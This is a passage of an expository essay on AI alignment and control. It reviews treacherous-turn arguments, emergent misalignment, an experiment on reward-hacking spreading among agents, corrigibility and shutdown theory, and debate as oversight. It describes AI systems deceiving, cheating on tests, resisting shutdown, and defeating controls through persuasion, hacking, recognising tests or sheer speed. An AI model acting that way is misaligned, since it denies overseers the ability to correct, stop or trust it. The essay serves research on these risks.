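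Danaher warns that Bostrom's assumptions about the treacherous turn significantly limit what we can know. Someone who accepts them can dismiss any amount of good behaviour as pretence. That makes good behaviour weak evidence of good aims, but it gives no reason to think the aims are bad. Evidence of bad aims would have to come from elsewhere, such as the model's internal workings or failed attempts at deception by systems that were not yet good at it.

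### The first critical try

The most informative test would be to give the system a real chance to seize power and see what it did. Nobody can run this test safely, because if the system took the chance, people could not retrain it and try again. Carlsmith (2024), in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, ties the “first critical try” to the first point, if any, at which AI systems could kill or disempower everyone if they tried.

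Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, argues from the history of engineering. NASA designed its Viking 1 lander to accept software updates by radio, so that engineers could correct mistakes after it reached Mars. In November 1982 they sent an update to protect its battery, but it accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and they never regained contact. The Mars Observer probe vanished in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser had leaked past a valve and built up during 11 months in space. NASA had flown earlier probes, tested this one on the ground and understood the physics very well, but it still had not learned enough to prevent the failure.

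Yudkowsky thinks AI developers are in a much worse position than NASA was, because they understand the inside of a model far less well than NASA understood space. He also compares testing a weaker system to lending someone ten dollars to decide whether to trust them with a billion.

Written out, the argument has three premises:

1. Some AI system will one day have a real chance to take over.
2. If it took over, people could not recover and try again.
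3. Experience with weaker systems will not tell developers reliably enough what that system would do.

Hardly anyone disputes that a complete takeover would be final. Carlsmith questions whether there has to be a first critical try, since people might prevent any system from gaining enough of an advantage to take over, for example by having several AI systems keep one another in check. Yudkowsky replies that this plan would also have to work the first time.

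Most of the disagreement is about how much developers can learn beforehand. Readers of Yudkowsky's essay quote replies by two researchers, Paul Christiano and Sam Marks, to an earlier version of his argument. Christiano expects people to learn a lot about alignment from experiments and trial and error. Marks points out that systems may start to deceive before they are any good at it. Carlsmith adds that developers might catch a system in a failed attempt to take over, and that the moon landing worked the first time because engineers had practised in similar enough but less dangerous situations. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* bases a policy for early systems on this hope, making safeguards that catch and correct a misaligned model a top priority even if nobody has solved alignment.

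Yudkowsky accepts that people can learn from weaker systems, but doubts that they will learn enough. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he said that none of the difficulties he described was impossible for human science to overcome, and imagined having a hundred years for the work. The two sides therefore disagree about how much of what works on weaker systems will carry over. Space missions are a poor guide to this because they are easier in one way and harder in another. A leaking valve doesn't try to deceive inspectors, as an AI system might, but engineers can't make a thousand copies of a probe and rerun its flight, as developers can with an AI system in testing.

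Developers may also face more than one critical try. One of Yudkowsky's readers points out that every more capable system might bring another. If each try has a 95% chance of going well, independently of the others, the chance that ten in a row go well is about 60%. An early success could improve the later odds, though, because a trustworthy system could help with its successors.

### Bad code and bad character

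Experiments on current models cannot reproduce a chance to seize power, but they can show whether training changes a model in the way its trainers expect. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found a case in which it did not. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, meaning that they gave the finished model some further training, on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws that nobody had asked for. The model then began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code.

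*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that the model's answers were misaligned 20% of the time on eight questions the researchers had selected, and 6% of the time on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) reports that control models did not show the effect, whether they were trained on secure code or on insecure code that the prompts presented as teaching material. The flawed code alone was therefore not enough to cause it. The model seems to have learned something about the kind of assistant that would put flaws in a stranger's program without saying so.

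*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* also looked for a mechanism and found a pattern of internal activity that was present before the fine-tuning and common to four unrelated subjects. When the researchers blocked this pattern throughout fine-tuning, misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. When they added it to a model without this fine-tuning, misaligned answers rose to as much as 45.4%.

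The effect varies a great deal. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) cites a team that found no broad misalignment after training the model Qwen3-32B on insecure code. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compared eight models across 13 training datasets and reports that two models with the same overall rate of bad answers may be misaligned in entirely different ways.

Deliberately bad training data is also an artificial cause, but a 2025 finding from Anthropic is closer to ordinary practice. MacDiarmid and colleagues showed that models which learned to cheat on Anthropic's own coding tasks went on to misbehave on unrelated tasks, according to *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* by Golechha, Black and Bloom.

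These results weaken the assumption that a flaw in training affects only the behaviour being trained. A superintelligence whose training rewarded small deceptions might become deceptive in general. But the GPT-4o model gave its bad answers openly, whereas a treacherous system would hide them. The experiments are also somewhat encouraging. If bad traits develop together, good ones may too, and researchers prevented the whole set of bad ones by blocking one internal pattern. They knew what to look for because they had already seen the bad behaviour.

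### Cheating that spreads between agents

A model's behaviour can also change without further training. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 AI agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The agent could submit correct code anyway, report the fault, or cheat by writing code just to pass the faulty test, which its instructions forbade. In many of the experiments, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' work.

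| Situation | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| Record shows only honest work | 4% |
| Record is empty, but agents know that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 33% |
| Record shows a cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |
| Record shows an accepted cheat | 94% |

Agents that had seen an accepted cheat often cheated again on a second problem, even though its record was empty. Their rate was 70%, compared with 32% for agents whose first record had been empty. The difference almost disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

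Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the code of six neighbours and one planted agent always cheated. Over three rounds, cheating on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% in networks where honest agents stayed silent, but ended at 12% where they posted warnings. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On the networks' second problem, nobody cheated.

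Writing correct code usually goes together with getting it accepted, but the faulty test let agents get code accepted without writing it correctly. Similarly, the care-home system could please the staff without pleasing the residents. But the agents may not have had either goal as a stable aim. Vaid suggests that they treated acceptance as permission, which would explain why it mattered so much whether a cheat was labelled accepted or rejected. The record also showed them how to pass the test, which would explain why many copied even rejected cheats.

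One model, Claude Opus 5.5, never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Different training may partly explain this, though Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

None of these agents was trying to gain power, and they worked on only one kind of task, so the study is more useful as a warning about testing. The same model with the same weights looked honest when it worked alone but dishonest when it worked with others. A developer that planned to guard a superintelligence with a team of AI helpers would therefore learn little by testing each helper separately.

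### The case that AI is easy to control

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope think pessimists have overlooked how much power developers have over a model. In *AI is easy to control* (2023), they put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%. Byrnes (2023) quotes much of their reasoning in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control”*.

Those who think developers can shape what a system wants compare training a model with bringing up a child. Parents cannot see or adjust the connections in a child's brain, so they rely on example, reward and punishment. These methods are crude, yet most children grow up reasonably kind and absorb the values of their culture. Developers, by contrast, can read every weight in a model and calculate which changes would produce the behaviour they want. They also control everything the model sees, and they can reset its memory and repeat an experiment as often as they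 like, so the model cannot learn from one run to the next that it is being studied.

Belrose and Pope also think that gradient descent would work against a treacherous turn. A system that secretly plots must use some of its network for plotting, and training would tend to repurpose that part for the task because doing so would improve the score. The care-home system would lose its secret plans the same way it lost other wasteful habits.

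Their remaining argument is about the order in which a system learns things. Pope, replying to critics, says that human values are easy for a network to learn and to connect to its decisions. A care-home system would therefore learn to act with ordinary kindness long before it could outwit all the staff, and would already be aligned by the time it was capable enough to be dangerous.

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), Belrose and Pope dispute an argument for expecting treachery, which holds that a system will probably end up with an unintended aim because far more unintended aims than intended ones would lead it to behave well in training. They point out that training doesn't choose at random among everything that fits the training data. Countless rules would correctly sort a set of training photographs into cats and dogs and then fail on every new photograph,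 yet networks regularly learn rules that work on new ones.

### How close is close enough?

Training might produce aims that are close to the intended ones but not exactly the same, and Yudkowsky has argued that this would not be good enough. In a passage that Danaher quotes, Yudkowsky compares it to getting nine of a phone number's ten digits right, which does not reach somebody 90% similar to the person you wanted. A species that shared nearly all human values but hardly minded boredom might spend its resources replaying one perfect experience for ever.

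Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, doubts that small differences between human values and an AI system's values must be catastrophic. People's values differ, and would probably still differ after long reflection. One person might even reach different conclusions depending on how the reflection went. A range of values is therefore acceptable, and an AI system with values in that range would be no worse a ruler than some other human being.

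The outcome then depends on the distance between a system's values and the ones its developers intended, which Grace calls *d*. More training examples should make *d* smaller. She compares this to computer-generated faces. A face without a nose looks badly wrong, but image models almost never produce one. A child drawing from memory might leave out the nose, just as a person writing down human values from memory might forget to include boredom. A system that learned from a vast number of examples would be unlikely to make either mistake.

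Grace acknowledges that *d* could be any size if training produces a system that only pretends to have the intended values. Her argument therefore counts against the claim that every imperfection is fatal, but it does not rule out a treacherous turn.

She also questions whether a capable system must pursue its aims relentlessly. It might act like "someone who is trying to make Walmart profitable", making plans and forecasts without looking for strange new ways to profit. The care-home system might run good homes in the usual way and never consider sedating anyone. Customers would often prefer such a system because it would surprise them less. This seems plausible for many AI products, but a developer that wants new science from a superintelligence will hope it finds methods that nobody expected.

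### MIRI's replies

MIRI expects that a superintelligence built with anything like today's understanding would cause human extinction. One of the main reasons, according to MIRI's *The Problem* (2024), is that such a system would very probably pursue the wrong goals. Nate Soares of MIRI replied to Belrose and Pope in *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* (2023), though he said he had only skimmed their essay.

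Soares replies that having a model's weights is very different from understanding what they do. He expects researchers to reach that understanding eventually, but thinks they will learn from it how to build more capable systems before they learn how to build safe ones. Pope answers that gradient descent can adjust a model's behaviour even if nobody understands how the model works. That is true of any behaviour developers can score, but it doesn't settle what the model would do in a situation they could never include in training, such as a real chance to take over.

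Soares distinguishes between knowing what people want and caring about it. He compares training with evolution, which favoured ancestors who left many descendants. Humans learned how reproduction works and then invented birth control, because they cared about things that had merely coincided with having children in earlier conditions. Pope rejects the comparison, arguing that evolution and gradient descent work so differently that the results of one do not predict the results of the other. He adds that his argument was about which values a network most easily builds into its decisions, not only about what it knows.

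Pope is right that evolution cannot show what gradient descent will do, but it does show that selecting for one thing can produce agents that want another. The video-game player showed the same thing on a small scale. Experiments are needed to find out how often this happens with human values in large models, and the results so far are mixed. Models usually behave well, but they can start to misbehave after a few thousand bad examples or exposure to one successful cheat.

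MIRI could use the same reasoning to answer Grace, although Soares was not writing about her. He expects what a system cares about to match human wishes within the range of situations and abilities covered by training, and to diverge from them outside it. If he is right, a small *d* in training would not guarantee a small *d* later. The image models in Grace's comparison make faces much like those they trained on, whereas a superintelligence would act in circumstances that were absent from its training examples.

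Soares also doubts that developers could reliably test a system with staged opportunities to seize power, because he expects a capable system to find ways to tell them from real ones. Developers would have to rely on a theory of how the system's thinking would change, and first theories often fail in new conditions. Even Newton's mechanics, which had been enormously successful, turned out to be wrong at very high energies.

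Byrnes, who is also more pessimistic than Belrose and Pope, thinks much of their case would be plausible if future systems learned the way today's language models do. But he expects the most powerful ones to keep changing their own weights while they work, as human brains do. Developers could not then assume that the system they tested yesterday was the one they were using today. He also notes that people can keep a desire secret for years without their brains overwriting it, so some kinds of learning evidently leave hidden aims in place.

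*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* objects that Yudkowsky and Soares rely on metaphors and offer no theory that data could prove wrong. This is a fair criticism of anyone who is nearly certain of catastrophe. But the optimists' forecast has a similar gap, since no experiment has shown how a superintelligence that behaved well in training would act once it no longer needed to behave well.

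## Would the system accept correction and shutdown?

Developers who cannot be sure that training has produced the right aims will want a way to stop the system and try again. This is easy with simple systems. In *The shutdown problem* (2024), the philosopher Elliott Thornley gives the example of MuZero, a game-playing system made by DeepMind. MuZero almost certainly doesn't know that people could shut it down, and it couldn't prevent them from doing so, so the decision is entirely theirs. Once a system understands its off switch and can interfere with it, the outcome also depends on the system's goals.

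A system can achieve most goals better if it keeps running. Thornley quotes Stuart Russell's line that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Engineers could make the shutdown switch very hard to tamper with, but the system might still mislead people about whether to press it, threaten them, or copy itself to another server.

Turner and colleagues supported this in 2021 by proving that ideal planners tend to avoid shutdown under most possible goals. The philosopher David Thorstad objects, in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), that a fact about most possible goals is little evidence of how a system with particular goals will behave. Some current models have interfered with shutdown in artificial tests, although Thorstad notes in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) that clearer instructions mostly stop this.

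### What corrigibility requires

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, gave the standard definition of a system that accepts correction. A corrigible system must do at least four things:

1. It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures that break, such as a shutdown button, or at least reports the fault.
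4. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or builds other systems.

Soares and colleagues wanted a system that has no reason to resist correction or shutdown, rather than one that wants to resist but can't. If a developer penalises deception but the system still gains from misleading people, it has a reason to look for ways of influencing their beliefs that the developer's definition of deception doesn't cover. Soares and colleagues compare such a penalty to adding a cooling element to a toaster that burns bread, so that it counteracts the heating coil.

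The paper "Corrigibility" makes the problem precise by studying a system with a single shutdown button. The system should shut down when somebody presses the button, and it should not prevent anyone from pressing it or cause them to press it. It should build other systems only if they obey the button too. Otherwise, it should pursue its normal goal as well as it can.

### Paying a system to shut down

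Developers could reward the system for shutting down when people press a shutdown button, but Soares and colleagues proved that this gives the system a reason to keep people from pressing it if the reward is too low, and to get it pressed if the reward is too high.

Suppose the system's normal work is worth 100 points to it, and there is a 50% chance that people will press the button. The system can change that chance to 10% or to 90% by diverting effort worth 10 points from its work. The table shows what it can expect from each choice.

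| Reward for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Prevent the pressing | Cause the pressing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 75 | **86** | 54 |
| 90 | **95** | 90 | 90 |
| 120 | 110 | 93 | **117** |

The system leaves the button alone only if the reward is between 77.5 and 102.5. If the system loses 1 point for interfering instead of 10, the range shrinks to 97.75–100.25. A more capable system would probably find ways to interfere that lose it fewer points, so the developer would have to set the reward more precisely as the capability gap widened.

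A system that wants people to press its shutdown button can be dangerous too. If it cannot press the button itself, it might do something alarming to make them press it. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) argues that this problem is manageable and that the desire for shutdown could be useful. It proposes giving a system the goal of shutting itself down and letting it reach that goal by doing useful work. If the system escaped control, it would switch itself off instead of harming anyone. But the developer has to keep the off switch out of the system's reach to get any work done, and this gives the system a reason to manipulate people.

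Stuart Armstrong suggested continually adjusting the system's reward so that shutting down is always worth exactly as much to it as continuing to run. The system would then have no incentive to influence whether its shutdown button is pressed. Soares and colleagues found two faults in a version of this idea.

A system designed not to care whether its shutdown button is pressed would also have no reason to keep the button working. If it were writing software to run heavy machinery on a building site, it would write software that ignored the button if that were even slightly cheaper. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) therefore distinguishes whether a system decides to obey from whether the system and everything it has built actually stop.

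The other fault is that the system has a reason to "manage the news". Suppose it will get 10 points if a coin lands heads and none if it lands tails, so it expects 5. It could build an arm that presses the shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, when carrying on is worth 10. The adjustment makes shutdown worth as much as carrying on, so the system now expects 10 points however the coin lands. An arm and a coin are harmless, but the same reasoning could lead a system to tamper with people who were likely to shut it down after what it considered good news.

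### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) tries to give the system an incentive to keep its off switch working. The system's goal is to satisfy a human's preferences, but it is uncertain what they are, so it treats the human's use of the switch as evidence about them.

The system is considering some action. It can bypass the switch and act at once, or it can switch itself off, which is worth 0. It can also defer, which means proposing the action and letting the human either allow it or switch the system off. Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is then worth

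0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

A human who always judged correctly would allow the action when it was good and switch the system off when it was bad. Deferring to that person is worth

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Now suppose the human makes the wrong choice at a rate *e*, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring is worth

0.6 × (1 − *e*) × 10 − 0.4 × *e* × 10 = 6 − 10*e*

Suppose a system can take an action at once or defer to a person who may block it. The action is worth 10 if it is good, −10 if it is bad and 0 if it is blocked, and the person misjudges it with probability *e*. If the system is 60% confident that the action is good, acting at once is worth 2 and deferring is worth 6 − 10*e*, so deferring is better only while *e* is below 0.4. At 95% confidence, acting at once is worth 9 and deferring is worth 9.5 − 10*e*, so *e* must be below 0.05. With these payoffs, a system that judges the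 action to be probably good will defer only to someone who is less likely to be wrong than it is.

| System's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring to a perfect human | Deferring pays if the human errs less often than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 80% | 6 | 8 | 20% |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 5% |
| 99.9% | 9.98 | 9.99 | 0.1% |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a system never does worse by deferring to a perfectly rational human, and that it does better if it is uncertain whether its action would be good or bad for the human. But a system that is certain what the human wants will defer only to a perfectly rational human. They give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car is certain of its task, and it would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch.

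A system that defers to people because it is uncertain what they want has less reason to defer as it learns. A superintelligence could probably learn a great deal about what people want, which would make it more confident. Its plans would also become harder for people to judge, so they would err more often. As the benefit of deferring shrinks, smaller losses from delay are enough to outweigh it. At 99.9% confidence, deferring even to a person who never errs gains only 0.01 in expected value, so a system that would lose more than that by waiting would not wait.

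If a system is confident because it is right, people are better off when it ignores their mistakes, just as the toddler is. The danger is a system that is confident and wrong, because people could no longer correct it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also point out that a system could know exactly what people value and still not know some fact about the world that people do. It would then have a reason to listen to them, although there would probably be fewer such facts for a superintelligence than for any other system.

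Thorstad has a better reply, which is that a request to shut down is a credible warning of catastrophe. In the table, a bad action loses only as much as a good one gains. If a bad action instead lost 1,000, a system that is 99.9% confident would defer to anyone who errs less than about 9% of the time, up from 0.1%. Even a very confident system could therefore have good reason to stop when people urgently asked it to. The reply is strongest if people are good at recognising catastrophes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a human who errs mainly when little is at stake, but people could easily misjudge a superintelligence's most important plans because they didn't understand them.

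Later work has made the game more general without removing the need for uncertainty. Wängberg and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game*, solved it for any beliefs the system might have and any pattern of human error. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the human sends the system information about their preferences, and the system uses it to estimate what the human wants. If the human is not fully rational, the system leaves its switch working only if it remains uncertain about those preferences. The paper suggests looking for starting beliefs that favour deference, but starting beliefs usually matter less as evidence accumulates.

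All these results assume that the system already wants what people want and is only unsure of the details. Soares and colleagues objected to relying on this assumption a year before the off-switch game appeared. In their example, a system is built to maximise people's internal satisfaction, and its programmers expect to correct it by telling it when they are dissatisfied. The system might be unsure whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, and try to find out. But it would resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people, because it has no doubt about the part of its goal that the programmers got wrong.

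### Thornley's theorems

Thornley asked how far the difficulty extends beyond systems that maximise a numerical score. His three theorems start from a system that can leave its shutdown button alone, try to stop it from being pressed, or try to get it pressed.

By the *First Theorem*, under certain assumptions, a system will try to prevent its shutdown button from being pressed if it would rather keep running, and to get the button pressed if it would rather stop. The theorem assumes that the system thinks at least one step ahead, has consistent preferences that don't depend on which other options are available, prefers a higher chance of an outcome it likes better, and doesn't mind tampering with the button as such.

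That would be harmless if the system had no preference either way. The *Second Theorem* shows why this is unlikely if its preferences are also complete, meaning that it ranks two options exactly equal whenever it prefers neither. Thornley imagines a system that discovers facts. It can have a short life or a long one, discovers between zero and five facts in either, and prefers more facts when the length is the same. There are 36 ways to pair a short life with a long one, and the system can rank the two equal in at most six. In each of the other 30 or more, it prefers one life and so has a reason to influence the button.

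Thornley's *Third Theorem* shows that whether a system gains more than it loses by tampering to prevent shutdown depends on how patient it is. If a system would rather discover 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today, then under mild assumptions it will give up the 50 to prevent a shutdown that would stop it from discovering the 101. A more patient system will sacrifice more, and patience is a large part of what makes a system useful.

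A developer could train the system to dislike tampering, so that one of the assumptions no longer holds. Thornley thinks this would help but not give much assurance. The system might learn to avoid only the kinds of tampering that came up in training, and then find others, such as building a decoy button or persuading people with misleading arguments. Its dislike might also be too weak to outweigh an unusually attractive opportunity to tamper.

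Thorstad objects that the theorems leave out the request to shut down. Thorstad's dog would rather eat something unpleasant it finds on a walk than leave it, but prefers to drop it when told to. A system could similarly prefer to keep running but prefer to stop when people ask. If it cared at all about human wishes, it would not be indifferent to tampering with its shutdown after being asked to stop. Thornley argues that it would be hard to build a system that always does what people want. Thorstad answers that this difficulty falls far short of showing that a system would cause a catastrophe after people had emphatically warned it not to.

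This shows that the theorems alone don't make disaster likely, but not that a superintelligence would resemble the dog. People have bred dogs for thousands of years to get along with humans, and a disobedient dog can do only limited damage. Thornley asks what would keep a system safe if training had failed to make it care about human wishes.

In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) present another theorem, meant to predict what training would produce. They consider a trained system in an unfamiliar situation, where it can either shut down or move to states that it can keep returning to. They treat every goal that fits the training as equally likely. If the system gives enough weight to the future, swapping the value of shutdown with the value of one of those other states turns any goal that favours shutdown into an equally likely goal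 that opposes shutdown. With nine such states, at most one goal in ten would favour shutdown.

Thorstad rejects the assumption that these goals are equally likely. A person who comes across an unattended pet albino snake could steal it, but they have learned from experience with other people's property to leave it alone. Trained networks also apply what they learn to new cases. This seems right, and Belrose and Pope made a similar point against arguments that count possible aims. The argument leaves open whether a system would carry over a general willingness to stop or only a habit of stopping in situations like those it met in training.

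### Systems with no preference for a longer life

Thornley's own proposal, in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), is to give up complete preferences and train systems to have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST). A trajectory is roughly one possible life of the system. The system can prefer one life to another of the same length, but it never prefers a shorter life to a longer one or the reverse, however good or bad either becomes.

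This differs from ranking them equal. Suppose you like mint ice cream better with chocolate chips. If you thought pistachio and plain mint exactly equal, adding chips to the mint would make you prefer it. But if you had no preference between the two, you might still have none after the chips were added. A POST system would never prefer a long life to a short one, however much the long life was improved.

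Thornley also assumes that a competent system won't give up anything to change the odds between outcomes when it has no preference between them. If a shop spun a wheel to choose your free ice cream and you had no preference among the flavours, you wouldn't bribe the seller to bias the wheel. Similarly, a POST system wouldn't give up anything to make a later shutdown more likely.

Thornley illustrates the result with a misaligned system that cares only about paperclips. It can allow shutdown, or give up one paperclip to resist.

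| Choice | Chance of a short life | Paperclips in a short life | Chance of a long life | Paperclips in a long life | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 90% | 1 | 10% | 3 | 1.2 |
| Resist | 10% | 0 | 90% | 2 | 1.8 |

A system that maximised expected paperclips would resist shutdown, because it expects 1.8 paperclips if it resists and 1.2 if it allows shutdown. A POST system compares the two options separately for each length of life. Allowing shutdown gives it 1 paperclip instead of 0 in a short life and 3 instead of 2 in a long one, so it allows shutdown.

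Unlike the reward in Soares and colleagues' model, Thornley's proposal doesn't depend on a precisely chosen number. The system won't resist shutdown as long as resisting would leave it worse off for each length of time it might run, even if greater capability makes that loss tiny. Training also doesn't have to make the system care about people, so Thornley hopes POST will be easier to instil than good aims.

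Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards shutdownable agents*, tested a way to train AI systems not to resist shutdown. They gave systems a series of similar tasks and reduced the reward each time a system chose a lifespan it had already chosen. The systems couldn't tell what they had chosen before, so they did best by choosing at random. The researchers trained two small language models this way, then gave them new problems in which they could pay to delay shutdown. The average probability of paying fell from 0.62 to 0.30 in one model and from 0.42 to 0.23 in the other. This is a substantial change from fairly simple training, but far from the reliability a superintelligence would require.

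### What could go wrong with POST

A POST system can be reckless. Thornley describes one whose goal is to increase its user's bank balance. It can earn $1 honestly, which makes it very likely to stay running and earn another $100, or steal $2, which will almost certainly get it shut down before it can earn the $100. Honest work brings in $100 on average, and stealing brings in only $3. But a POST system compares only outcomes in which it runs for the same length of time, and in each of those comparisons stealing brings in a dollar more, so it steals.

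Thornley replies that people can then shut the system down and retrain it to avoid crime. If so, only POST has to be right on the first critical try, and developers can correct the other aims later. That would be much better than having to get everything right at once. But a reckless superintelligence might do irreversible damage before anyone tried to shut it down, even if it was willing to stop.

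The system could also block its own shutdown without meaning to. Thornley's example is a paperclip factory that happens to stand on top of the only shutdown button. Several buttons would solve that case. A system that had spread across thousands of data centres simply to work faster would be harder to shut down.

Another difficulty is that survival can be evidence of the system's power. Suppose the system reasons that if it resisted shutdown and survived, it must be very powerful and could make 10 paperclips in its long life instead of 2. Resisting is then better in a long life and worse in a short one, so the rule against making sacrifices for a longer life no longer determines whether it resists. Thornley expects this effect to shrink as a system learns how powerful it is. Knowledge would then make a POST system safer, whereas it makes the system in the off-switch game less willing to defer.

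POST doesn't remove the incentive to manage the news either. A system might build a robot in advance that would resist shutdown on its behalf if things went well. It might also build successors that lack POST, and Thornley and his coauthors concede in a discussion of *Towards shutdownable agents* that POST alone doesn't rule this out. Thornley answers that exact copies would keep POST, and that a system trying to build something different would have an alignment problem of its own. It would also have no reason to spend extra resources on secrecy, so people would probably notice. This is less reassuring if the system's ordinary work is too complicated for people to follow.

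Thorstad's main complaint is that POST makes a system less useful, a loss he calls a safety tax. In one of his examples, a system collects coins in a simple game and can press a button to make the game last longer. An ordinary system presses it to collect more coins, but a POST system presses it only about half the time, however many coins the longer game offers. Cullen and colleagues found that their POST-trained systems did better than ordinary ones on new games, by 11% and 18%, but they scored each system only against what was possible in the game length it had chosen, so these results don't measure the loss Thorstad describes.

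Thornley argued that a system with Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST) can still plan ahead. It acts as though it cannot change its chance of being shut down, but a person who believed the same about death would still save for next year. POST should therefore make a system only slightly less useful for most work, but much less useful for jobs that require it to protect its own operation. A developer in a close race might not accept even a small loss of usefulness.

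### Other formal designs

Rubi Hudson's *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes how to convert any goal into a corrigible version. The converted system chooses its actions as though it could reject a shutdown request without losing anything, so it gains nothing by preventing one, and it accepts a request when one comes. The method meets Soares and colleagues' requirements for a single system, and an extension covers any systems that system builds. Because the method works with any goal, it avoids the off-switch game's assumption that the system already serves people, though a developer still has to give the system the converted goal.

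*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) combines several of these ideas. Utilities are non-Archimedean when some things matter more than any quantity of others. One of Thornley's worries about training a system to dislike tampering was that an attractive enough opportunity could outweigh the dislike. This could not happen if obeying a shutdown instruction ranked above any amount of useful work. The ranking would not help, however, if the system had too narrow an idea of what counted as obeying.

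A corrigible system might also stop being corrigible if someone altered it. Aran Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no general procedure can check whether an arbitrary system is still safe after an attacker has modified it. Checking is possible over a limited number of future steps, so a developer could in principle certify a system for a fixed period and then check it again, as long as the system still allowed the check.

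## How do the odds change as the capability gap grows?

A wider capability gap does not weaken every method of control in the same way, because different abilities undermine different methods.

| Ability | Control it weakens | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Human approval and informational boxing | A system that can change a guard's mind doesn't have to break the barrier. |
| Hacking | Software limits on access | A limit enforced by software lasts only until the system finds a flaw in that software. |
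| Long-range planning | Checking actions one at a time | Every step of a long plan can look harmless by itself. |
| Awareness of being tested | Tests and tripwires | A system that can tell a test from real use can behave differently in each. |
| AI research | Stunting | A system that can improve itself, or design a successor, can restore abilities that the developer withheld. |
| Speed | Human review and shutdown | The damage may be complete before anyone has read the first report. |

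Because these abilities will probably grow unevenly, some safeguards may fail before others.

Speed is already a problem with today's systems. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how reviewers start to trust automated output too much and approve requests by reflex when AI agents send them more than they can properly check. In time, the reviewers may lose the skills they need to notice a mistake.

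### Judging work that one could not do

Overseeing a superintelligence would mean checking work that no person could have produced. People can sometimes do this, because checking work can be much easier than producing it. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of a sudoku. Solving one may mean trying many combinations, but checking a finished grid only requires confirming that each of its 27 rows, columns and boxes contains every digit from 1 to 9.

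Mathematical proofs are the best case for human oversight. A proof may take years to find, but once someone has written it out in full, a simple program can check each step, regardless of how the proof was found. The capability gap then hardly matters, because even a superintelligence could not get a false theorem past a sound checker. People would still have to make sure that the theorem meant what they thought it meant.

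Checking loses its advantage when no short test covers everything that matters. Wei's other example is a large website, which engineers take years to build but anyone can quickly try out. Trying it out shows that the pages load, but not that the site is secure. An attacker might need only one hidden flaw. A dishonest programmer would know where it was, while the reviewer would have to search the whole site.

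Checking work can even be harder than producing it. A programmer can easily write a program that eventually stops, but no general method can tell whether an arbitrary program will stop. Checking is harder here because the programmer can stick to programs that are easy to understand, while the checker has to handle any program submitted. Reviewers can avoid this problem by rejecting anything too complicated to check, but they would then reject much of the work they wanted a superintelligence to do.

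Alignment research is a worrying example because developers hope AI systems will do much of it. Much of the field relies on informal arguments, which can look convincing even when they contain mistakes. As the capability gap grows, this work becomes harder for people to follow, and a dishonest system gets better at hiding mistakes in it.

### Debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes using a second AI system to point out flaws that a person would miss. Two equally capable systems answer a question and take turns criticising each other, and a human judge decides who wins. In one example, the question is where to go on holiday, and one system suggests Alaska while the other suggests Bali. Bali sounds warmer, but the first system points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. The second replies that an express service takes only two weeks.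 The judge could not have listed every relevant fact, but can follow this one line of argument.

The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". This is clearly true in some cases. Suppose one system states how many prime numbers there are below a billion, and its opponent says the figure is wrong. The judge cannot count them all, so the first system must also state how many are in each half of the range. If the total is false, the figure for at least one half must be false, and the opponent identifies that half. After about 30 halvings, they are arguing about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime.

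*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proved that a judge may need to read very little. One debater writes out every step of a calculation, and the other points to one step it says is wrong. If the calculation has about a million simple logical steps, the judge reads 20 bits to find the disputed step and 3 more to check it.

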